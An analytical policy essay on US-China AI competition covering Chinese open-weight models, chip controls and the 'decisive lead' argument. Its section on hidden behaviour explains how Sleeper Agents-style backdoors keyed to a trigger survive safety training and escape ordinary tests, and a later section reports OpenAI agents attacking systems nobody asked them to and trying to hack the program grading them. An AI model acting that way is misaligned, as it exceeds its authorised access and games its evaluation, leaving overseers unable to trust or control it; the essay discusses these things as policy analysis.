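OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models, found that open-weight models received 60% of the tokens sent from the United States in August 2026. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that most of these models were Chinese. The 60% figure probably overstates open-weight models' share of all American use, because OpenRouter's users like to try different models, and a bank that has a contract with one American developer doesn't need the service. But the figure also leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines, as Airbnb does.

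Download counts, by contrast, overstate use. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, according to War on the Rocks. That is about twice the population of the United States, so many must come from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. People have also built more than 100,000 other models from Qwen, according to a paper for a congressional commission cited by longform.social. That suggests more serious use, though some of these models are surely student projects.

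The degree of dependence on a model reflects how long it would take to replace and what would go wrong in the meantime. DoorDash's estimate comes closer to measuring this than any download count, and it is reassuring for most of the company's uses.

### Routers, drones and downloaded files

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police departments and power companies were using widely by the time Washington restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

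People fear this equipment largely because its maker can change it after selling it. In 2021 Bloomberg reported, citing former officials, that an update to Huawei equipment had carried malicious code into an Australian telecommunications network in 2012. Huawei denied it. Ordinary updates can also change a product substantially. In January 2025 DJI changed its software so that drones in the United States would warn pilots about restricted airspace instead of refusing to enter it.

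A developer cannot do this to weights that someone has already downloaded because, as Khawam stresses, it loses control of them once it publishes them. A model that a company accesses on the developer's servers is much more like the Huawei case, and in some respects worse.

| | Huawei or DJI equipment | Chinese model on Chinese servers | Downloaded Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker change it after sale? | Yes, through updates | Yes, at any moment | No |
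| Can the maker cut it off? | It can withhold updates and parts, or send a harmful update | Yes | No, though it can withhold new versions |
| Does the maker receive data? | Possibly | Yes | Only if the user's system sends it |
| Can the owner inspect it? | Partly | Only by asking it questions | Fully, but nobody can yet explain what most of the numbers do |
| How hard is it to replace? | A crew has to visit every tower | Often easy | From almost no time to six months at DoorDash |

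The chairmen argue that models are in one way worse than equipment, because it is much harder to find every copy of a model than to find a radio on a tower. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, as happened with Composer 2. A bill of materials would help trace these copies if companies filled it in honestly.

The comparison also works better where Chinese companies supply more than the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) describes a strategy of giving the weights away and selling the surrounding technology, as Huawei did in telecommunications. A foreign ministry that ran Qwen on Alibaba's cloud, with Alibaba's engineers maintaining it, would depend on Alibaba even though the weights were free. Airbnb does not depend on Alibaba in this way because it uses an American provider.

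### If Beijing stopped the releases

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

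If Beijing did bar new releases, Airbnb's assistant would keep working, but the company would gradually fall behind competitors with newer models unless it switched to an American one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are currently Chinese, so for a while Airbnb might have to accept a worse model or pay more. The expense across the whole economy would perhaps be large, but it would build up too slowly to be of much use for blackmail. The threat would also weaken each time Beijing used it, because customers would look for other suppliers.

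Microsoft and other supporters of open weights make almost the reverse of the committees' argument. In a public letter, Microsoft (2026) said that open-weight models keep customers from becoming locked into a single provider. This is true of any particular version, whichever country it comes from, but customers who need every new version from the same developer can still become locked in.

### Hidden behaviour

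A developer can choose what goes into a model, even if it later loses control of it. The known examples are mostly political, such as the official line that was so hard to remove in the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's tests. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told Congress that his company, Anthropic, had tested DeepSeek's R1 as a content moderator. R1 gave harsher ratings to posts that criticised governments for human rights violations, including posts about Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. A company that used R1 to moderate its customers' comments might therefore suppress complaints about an American police force without anyone intending it.

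The House committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. In a test of this kind that CrowdStrike published in November 2025, R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary cases, but in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage. Either way, a customer who installs the code faces much the same risk, but few American programmers mention Tibet in their prompts.

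A deliberate backdoor would be more dangerous. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor unless a tester happened to try the right year. In later work, Anthropic researchers could usually tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, but they had planted those backdoors themselves, and a foreign intelligence agency might hide one better.

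There seems to be no public case of a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese open-weight model. It is somewhat reassuring that thousands of researchers can examine the weights, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. But failing to find a backdoor is limited evidence that a model has none, because *Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can be trained to behave normally until a specific trigger appears in its input.

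To exploit a backdoor, an attacker must be able to trigger it, and the model must be able to do something harmful. Any Airbnb guest could send the company's assistant a message containing the trigger, but Airbnb can deny the assistant permission to do harmful things, such as opening other guests' records, without knowing whether a backdoor exists. It is harder to prevent harm this way with a coding tool, because its purpose is to write software that will run elsewhere. The committees' idea of restricting high-risk functions addresses this danger well, and would do so better if it also covered tools that write software for those functions.

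### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Even if no Chinese model contains a backdoor, the United States might lose economic power to China. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, strengthen a country mainly when its businesses use them widely, and that inventing them first matters less. According to a more common view, countries rise by dominating new industries and collecting the profits.

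Ding's main historical example is the decades before the First World War, when Germany led the world in the new chemical industry but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, which depended more on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Such changes are slow. American factories got much of their benefit from electricity only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

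A country can gain more from a weaker AI model if more of its economy uses it. Suppose one country's model raises the output of businesses that use it by 12%, and those businesses produce 30% of the country's output. Total output then rises by 3.6%. If a rival's model raises output by only 10% but is used across 60% of its economy, the rival's total output rises by 6%.

If Ding is right, delaying China's best model by a year does little to reduce its economic power, because adoption takes far longer than a year. Limits on chips for running models might do more, since every factory that uses AI needs some computing power. But *Two Loops* (2026), a paper written for Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that cheap open models are already spreading through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots. These deployments produce real-world data that American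 developers cannot easily copy, and efficient models need fewer advanced chips.

On Ding's account, the United States should protect the spread of AI through its economy, and banning American companies from using Chinese models would slow that spread. When Airbnb uses Qwen to answer guests more cheaply, the American economy gets the productivity gain. Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of the world's open models, used a Zhipu model to analyse and respond to a break-in, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models*.

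Ding's theory is based on a few industrial revolutions, and software may spread faster than machine tools did. The theory also concerns national economic power, so it has little bearing on harms that a single user, such as a hacker with a new exploit, could cause. It would matter less if a frontier model could itself greatly speed up invention and adoption, as people who fear a decisive lead expect.

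### Keeping China dependent on American chips

The committee's press release on the November report was titled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the same word to defend selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

Nvidia's version of this argument depends on software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools the company has been improving for almost twenty years. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work, so companies that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to switch. Huawei then has fewer customers, less money for research and fewer engineers finding faults in its chips. If companies can't buy American chips, they have to switch, and Huawei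 improves. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025, saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

Supporters of the controls can accept most of this. Rhodium Group observed in early 2025 that American policy already treated greater Chinese self-reliance as an acceptable downside, on the theory that China would still struggle to make enough chips. Supporters can also argue that dependence is useful only if Washington can exploit it. A chip, like a downloaded model, keeps working after the supplier stops selling, so a cut-off would hurt China only gradually, and Chinese laboratories would have the computing power in the meantime.

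Beijing also sees risks in relying on American chips. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, after Washington had agreed to license the more powerful H200, Beijing reportedly blocked it at customs, then approved a first batch for a few large companies.

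These limits suggest that Huang is right about what Chinese companies would buy if allowed to choose, since otherwise Beijing would not need to stop them. But they also make the strategy much less likely to work. Beijing can let in American chips when Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and block them when Huawei needs customers, so China benefits from the chips while depending little on them.

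The SCALE Act, a proposal before Congress, tries to meet both concerns. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China’s History of AI Chip Smuggling*, it would tie chip exports to China's own production capacity, so China could not import advanced chips unless it already had a large-scale supply of them. American chips would then mostly compete with Chinese ones instead of filling a gap in China's supply. The rule would require an accurate estimate of Huawei's output, which Huawei has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

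### The seven questions

The chairmen name at least one final harm from dependence, the cost of another "rip and replace" programme, and explain how the country might have to pay it. They give no comparable explanation of how lost sales or a weaker economy would endanger anyone.

| Question | Lost sales | Loss of economic power | Dependence on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why? | Chinese developers, to win customers; the state, to support them | Chinese industry and government, to raise productivity | The Chinese government, for leverage or spying |
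| With what AI capability? | Cheap models close to the frontier | Models good enough for factories and logistics | Any widely used model, perhaps with hidden behaviour |
| By what steps? | Clear up to the lost sale | Clear from adoption to productivity; vague from there to a security harm | Clear for models on Chinese servers; for downloaded weights, only through hidden behaviour or withheld versions |
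| Whom does it harm, and how badly? | American developers, while their former customers gain | No victim named | Companies and taxpayers who pay for replacements; no estimate for AI |
| By when? | Already happening | Over decades, if Ding is right | The chairmen warn against waiting five years |
| On what evidence? | Prices, downloads and OpenRouter's data | Industrial history; little measurement of AI so far | Three companies; tests showing political bias and insecure code; no public backdoor |
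| What difference does the policy make? | A ban would help developers and cost their customers money; unmeasured | Frontier controls probably do little; a ban at home might slow American adoption | Testing and bills of materials would help find risky models; unmeasured |
| Grade | Asserted | Asserted | Partly specified |

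## The claim that a Chinese lead would be decisive

On Ding's theory, being a year ahead in AI matters little, because a new technology takes decades to change an economy. People who fear a Chinese lead expect AI to be an exception, since it may be able to improve itself. Their argument has four steps.

1. AI systems take over AI research. This is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, in the full form without human work.
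2. The developer that gets there first improves faster than its rivals, so a lead of a few months grows.
3. The leading country turns its better AI into a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to let it overpower all rivals by military or economic means.
4. If that country is China, the CCP uses the advantage against others.

The argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon, so it is the broadest threat model behind American policy, and it supports the broadest restrictions. If a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates the rest, every chip that reaches China matters, including chips for civilian uses such as reading X-rays.

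### How its supporters put it

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to China in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought millions of copies of an AI researcher might make a decade of progress in a year. He compared the military result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons defeated Iraq's army in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

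In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei tied the argument to chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. If China could get them, both sides would have it, and Amodei thought China might then move ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. In this account, equally good AI would be enough for China to become dominant. That strengthens the case for controls, but it also means much of the danger comes from China's industrial base.

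In May 2026, Anthropic put the desired lead at 12 to 24 months, which it said could allow American laboratories to release a model in 2028 that China could not match until 2029 or 2030. The company uses the word "race" but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good.

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down for safety, but not so much that China moved ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, quotes him as agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei thought so because Chinese projects would neglect safety and, if they escaped disaster, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

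Bessent's own remarks have been much briefer. In April he said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," according to Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he told an audience at a Breitbart event in September that "nothing else would matter" if China were to "pull away from us on AI". "Pull away" is more precise than "win" because it describes a growing gap. But on their own, both remarks assert a threat without explaining what China would do next.

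### Does a small lead grow?

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Full recursive self-improvement would go further, and he wants American law to set speed limits that prevent it.

Faster research doesn't necessarily put a follower more months behind. Suppose Chinese laboratories repeat every American advance six months later. They will also get AI researchers six months later, and will speed up in turn. The lag stays at six months, but each month now contains more progress, so the lag matters more. If capability doubles every *d* months, a follower who is *L* months behind trails by a factor of

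2^(*L*/*d*).

A six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. No single number measures what an AI can do, but the pattern explains why people who expect very fast progress worry about leads that would otherwise seem trivial.

The lag itself will grow only if the leader has something that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same stage. The obvious candidate is compute. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this loop speeds up as models do more of the research. Parrack (2026) makes a similar argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* and puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. Once chips can run AI systems that do research, a country with more chips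 has more researchers. If Chinese laboratories advanced only a third as fast as American ones, they would fall eight months further behind in a year.

Several factors make a decisive lead less likely. Part of AI research consists of waiting for experiments, and software can't always shorten the wait. If AI did 90% of the work instantly but the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. A follower also has an easier job than the leader, because it knows what is possible and can copy some of it. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the ease of catching up as a separate question from how far AI will progress, and lists espionage, leaked weights and distillation among the ways to catch up. An American laboratory could prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but thieves would then have more reason to go after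 the weights.

So far the lag has not visibly grown. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag of open-weight models was shrinking slightly. Both comparisons cover only hacking, and American companies may have better models that they haven't released. The acceleration Amodei describes was only a few months old when Zhipu released GLM-5.3, so the second step may still prove right.

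Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how export controls affect China's computing power, so it is more useful for that step of the argument than for the two that follow. Fewer chips may well slow Chinese research, but whether slower research makes anyone safer depends on what a country can do with a lead.

### From better AI to power

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) examines this step in detail in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes that one country builds it, and concludes that dominance would not automatically follow. The country would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

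He identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and more productive capacity;
- influence over what people around the world read and watch;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Being first in AI could make a country weaker. Losing control of a system would probably weaken the country that built it, and so could the political effects if many people lost their jobs and turned against the government.

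Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, criticizes Amodei more bluntly. He says Amodei argues that China could dominate democracies because it is authoritarian and might lead in AI, but doesn't explain the steps in between. In competitive debating, Bauschard writes, "we would call this an incomplete link chain." He also asks what China would lead in, since the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, cars and hospitals. He agrees that some gaps would matter a great deal, for example if a Chinese system could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could not detect the attack or recover from it.

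The charge is fair to the sentence about drones but less fair to Anthropic's longer paper. There, Anthropic argues that AI will shorten research in chips, biotechnology and materials, and that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". But that speed is plausible only for software, because a better hacking model needs only computers to run on, while a better missile needs a factory, fuel and test flights.

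A short lead could therefore matter soonest in hacking. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June that even six days would matter, because the United States could use them to find and fix holes in its systems, or China could use them to exploit those holes (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). His example is more concrete than anything Bessent has offered in public, but it describes a damaging lead, not a decisive one. Many organisations could not install the fixes in six days anyway.

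Economic dominance would take longer, unless growth became extraordinary. Suppose two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year. If AI raises the other's growth to 10%, the other will be 14% larger after two years, which is not enough to overpower anyone. If AI doubled its output every year, it would be almost four times as large after two years, but no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. People who expect a decisive lead are mostly thinking of something like this faster growth, in which AI designs robots and the robots build factories.

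Nuclear weapons make military dominance harder still. Iraq had none in 1991, but the United States keeps some of its missiles on submarines that are hard to find. Suppose eight of these are at sea, and AI gives China a 90% chance of sinking each one before it fires. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of sinking all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To be 95% sure of sinking them all, China would need a success rate of about 99.4% against each. It would also have to destroy the American missiles on land at the same time. AI might give China another way to prevent retaliation, such as blocking the order to fire or building defences that stop nearly every missile. A country that still fears retaliation does not have a decisive lead, so those are the capabilities to look for.

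The United States once had a similar lead in nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American monopoly lasted just four years, and argues that competitors would replicate AGI too. During those years the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and tightened its control over Eastern Europe, although it had no bomb. The Americans had only about fifty bombs in 1948 and did not want another war. The comparison is imperfect because AGI, unlike a bomb, could help design a better version of itself. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of other innovations that are not themselves weapons, and regards it as an addition to existing international security.

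### Is China trying to build general AI first?

The evidence is mixed. American Affairs reports that the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have explicitly said their mission is to reach AGI by making language models larger, an approach most leading American developers also believe in. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* refers to "China's push toward AGI" and warns that the United States and its allies lack the means to follow Chinese programmes closely enough.

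Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government has priorities other than AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes an account of the 2024 National People's Congress in which most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal and proposals for basic research on it tended to get sidelined. A year earlier, some delegates had called for an AGI moonshot. The government's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game" from American ones. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

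Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's chips also suggest that it isn't racing for a decisive lead in AI. If it thought a lead of a few months would decide the future of the world, it would probably have bought every chip it could and put off promoting Huawei's.

Stokes calls China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix". He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI development the way it guides Silicon Valley's. This seems the best reading of the evidence, though a secret programme would leave little trace in speeches and plans.

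If China is mostly building robots and cheap models rather than aiming for AGI, American companies can spend more time on safety without losing their lead. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to catch up, because China could decide to aim for AGI later and would already have the engineers. China might also reach AGI without government encouragement, since Zhipu and Moonshot are already trying.

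### What would the CCP do with a decisive lead?

People who want America to win are often worried about different outcomes. China might dominate other countries by force or threats. It might become so rich and admired that other countries adopt its system, as many adopted American ways after the Cold War. Or the CCP might make itself impossible to remove from power. Amodei's sentence about drones describes domination. Anthropic's paper is more about influence, specifically the risk that authoritarian governments will shape the rules and norms of AI, but it also covers permanent CCP rule and the military balance.

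Chinese domination would be the worst of these harms for Americans, and some critics think it is the least supported. China has one acknowledged military base overseas, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. China's only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. It officially spends less than 2% of its output on its armed forces, a smaller share than the United States does, and it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has little modern record of overthrowing distant governments. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* adds that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people and "does not mean the country poses a threat to others".

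China's lack of distant wars may reflect weakness more than restraint, since a country that cannot send an army across an ocean fights its neighbours. China sent troops into Korea in 1950, fought India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969, and invaded Vietnam in 1979. It also claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Beijing regards Taiwan as an internal matter, but that probably would not reassure the 23 million people who live there.

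The third reply is that ambitions change with power. In 1895 a European could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with a tiny army. Within five years it had taken the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain and annexed Hawaii. If AI made China overwhelmingly strong, its conduct when it was weaker would be a poor guide to how it would then act. But this argument applies to any country, including the United States, and almost no evidence could count against it.

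Together these replies make a narrower danger plausible. With a large enough lead, China might take Taiwan, and the United States might not dare to intervene. China could then press its claims against Japan or the Philippines, with the United States similarly deterred. This would be a terrible outcome, and it could happen even if China couldn't overpower all its rivals and had no interest in ruling the United States.

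It is harder to show how a loss of prestige would lead to a final harm. If Kenya's government chose Chinese models and copied Chinese internet laws, Kenyans might lose some freedom. But Kenya could reverse those choices later, and it is unclear why a Chinese lead of a year or two in AI would persuade it to make them, since people don't always admire the politics of the country that makes the most popular technology.

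The danger of a CCP that nobody can remove would fall mainly on people in China. Delaying China's progress in AI also does least to prevent this outcome. If sufficiently powerful AI would let the party make itself permanent, a two-year American lead delays this by two years, unless somebody uses that time to stop it. Few American officials would say publicly that they want to overthrow the Chinese government, but Chinese officials may suspect that they do, which gives them a reason to fear falling behind.

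### AI that nobody controls

The argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Bauschard points out that Amodei treats AI as an obedient tool when he discusses China, though he warns in the same essay that it might escape human control. An AI that no one controls could harm Americans whether it was built in China or the United States.

Amodei's own example comes from OpenAI, an American company. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of its agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He acknowledges that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These cases weaken his claim that American companies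 are "carefully preventing" risks that Chinese projects will run, although the Chinese record on published safety tests is worse.

Anthropic argues that a large lead makes caution possible. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A company that is 18 months ahead can spend six of those months on safety and still be a year ahead. This is probably the best argument for a lead, and it doesn't depend on dominating anyone. But the lead helps only if American companies slow down, and they also compete with each other. And if the industry spends its whole lead on safety, it has no military advantage left.

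Fear of China can also lead officials to resist guardrails. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Suppose that racing cuts the chance of a decisive Chinese lead from 10% to 5%, but raises the chance that someone loses control of a powerful system from 5% to 12%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing has made things worse. These numbers are invented, and other people would choose very different ones. But a case for racing should include both changes, and the claim that "nothing else would matter" leaves out the added risk of losing control.

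Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "cannot be won – only survived". Beall (2025) still wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, and he also proposed a narrow dialogue on superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if the two countries could verify it.

Some of that dialogue has begun. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He maintains that the Chinese are willing to talk only because the United States is ahead, and Anthropic thinks talks will go best if the American lead is large. The agreement is equally consistent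 with Bessent's explanation and with the simpler one that neither government wants to lose control of its own AI.

Beijing has called Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026). The plan asks Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

### Could an American lead provoke an attack?

A decisive lead would frighten the country without it. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to build AGI, they might act while they still could. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there would quickly cut off the American supply.

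The American analyst Stokes recommends that US officials rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project and prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds first. Someone in Beijing probably has similar plans.

Some strategists believe this mutual fear could keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to a monopoly on powerful AI, its rival would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Neither country would try for a monopoly, because each would expect to be sabotaged. To make the arrangement safer, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see some of what happened inside the centres.

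A government would struggle to know when to act. Foreign instruments detect a nuclear test within minutes, but Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Sabotage could also fail, since bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and it could start the war that both countries wanted to avoid. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the greatest risk comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. On this account the two are hard to separate, because the ambiguity is one reason the race is dangerous.

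If the 12 to 24 month American lead that supporters aim for would be decisive, Beijing has a strong reason to prevent it, by force if necessary. If it would not be decisive, a Chinese lead of the same length probably wouldn't be either, and "game over" is wrong. Supporters can answer that the United States would not abuse a decisive lead and China would. Even if that is true, it would reassure Chinese leaders only if they believed it, and they have little reason to trust an American company's assurance.

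A shorter lead would avoid much of the problem. A lead long enough to repair software and test models, but too short to disarm anyone, would make Americans safer without threatening China's survival. Supporters who want this kind of lead could say so, and say how long it needs to be.

### The seven questions

The three outcomes need separate answers, because they harm different people and a delay affects them differently.

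| Question | China dominates other countries | Other countries adopt China's system | Nobody can remove the CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why? | Chinese leaders, to take Taiwan and coerce rivals | Chinese companies and officials, to win customers and set rules | The CCP, to stay in power |
| With what AI capability? | AI that improves itself fast enough to outclass other countries' forces | Good, cheap models | AI that replaces people in surveillance and the use of force |
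| By what steps? | Clear up to faster research; sketchy from there to overcoming nuclear deterrence | Vague | Clear in outline |
| Whom does it harm, and how badly? | Taiwan and American allies first; no estimate | No particular victim | More than a billion people in China |
| By when? | Anthropic's scenarios are for 2028; Bessent gives no date | No date | No date |
| On what evidence? | Faster AI research in 2026; China's claim to Taiwan; no visible growth in the lag | Slanted chatbots and exports of surveillance systems | Xinjiang; smaller police recruitment after purchases of facial recognition |
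| What difference does the policy make? | Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, which could protect Taiwan or provoke an attack | Probably little; unmeasured | A delay, unless someone uses the time to prevent it |
| Grade | Partly specified | Asserted | Partly specified |

Officials could test the second step of the argument without waiting for a crisis. Stokes recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. If it published the lag between the best American and Chinese models every few months, using the same tests each time, outsiders could see whether AI-assisted research was widening the lag from five months to nine, or whether Chinese laboratories were keeping up.

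## Whether the policies fit the harms

American officials use the same chip controls against Chinese weapons, hacking and policing, and against a Chinese lead in AI. These require very different amounts of computing power, so a control can work well against one and have little effect on another.

To match a measure to a harm, an analyst names the input that the harm depends on, then estimates how much of it the attacker needs, how much the measure takes away, and what the measure costs everyone else. Write *A* for the amount the attacker could otherwise get, *R* for the amount the measure removes, and *N* for the amount the harm requires. The measure prevents the harm only if

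*A* − *R* < *N*.

Otherwise it can at most make the harm slower or more expensive.

The order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal agencies clearly fits the harm it is meant to prevent. Spying through a chatbot depends on what officials type into it, and the order stops nearly all of those prompts with little disruption, because officials can use another chatbot. Fitting a policy to the harm is harder with chips, because the same chip can be used by a missile laboratory or a video app.

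### A few thousand chips

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, is a good yardstick because the company published how much computing it took. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. That works out to about 1,361 hours, or 57 days. The company estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. This covers only the final training, not earlier research and experiments. Frontier models today need far more computing than V3 did.

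The share of China's chips this represented can only be estimated, because nobody has an exact total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, attempts to count every chip that Chinese companies own or rent. It compares each chip's peak speed with that of an H100 and estimates the total at about 2.8 million "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

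| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so DeepSeek-V3's cluster would be roughly 1/1,400 of China's compute. Even if export controls removed 90% of that compute, a cluster of this size would take up less than 1% of the rest.

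Beijing would have little trouble reserving that much for the PLA. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country like an electrical grid. The government might not even have to take chips from anyone, because many may be idle. For ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models and assumed that only 10–30% of the country's chips are working at any given moment. He also reached a total of about 2.8 million, but the match is weaker support for that figure than it appears, because changing the assumed share by one percentage point moves his total by about 186,000.

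A military project may need more chips than V3 did. Ten times as many would be 0.7% of China's total, and a hundred times as many would be about 7%. Other users would notice a loss of 7%, but a government that thought the project urgent could manage it.

A cap on total compute can't stop the PLA from training a model to recognise ships, or China's police from scanning a billion people's messages. The scanning might take about as many chips as DeepSeek-V3's training cluster had.

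### Harms that need millions of chips

Frontier training and mass deployment, by contrast, can use up a large part of a country's compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. That is about 60% of the compute ChinaTalk attributes to all of China.

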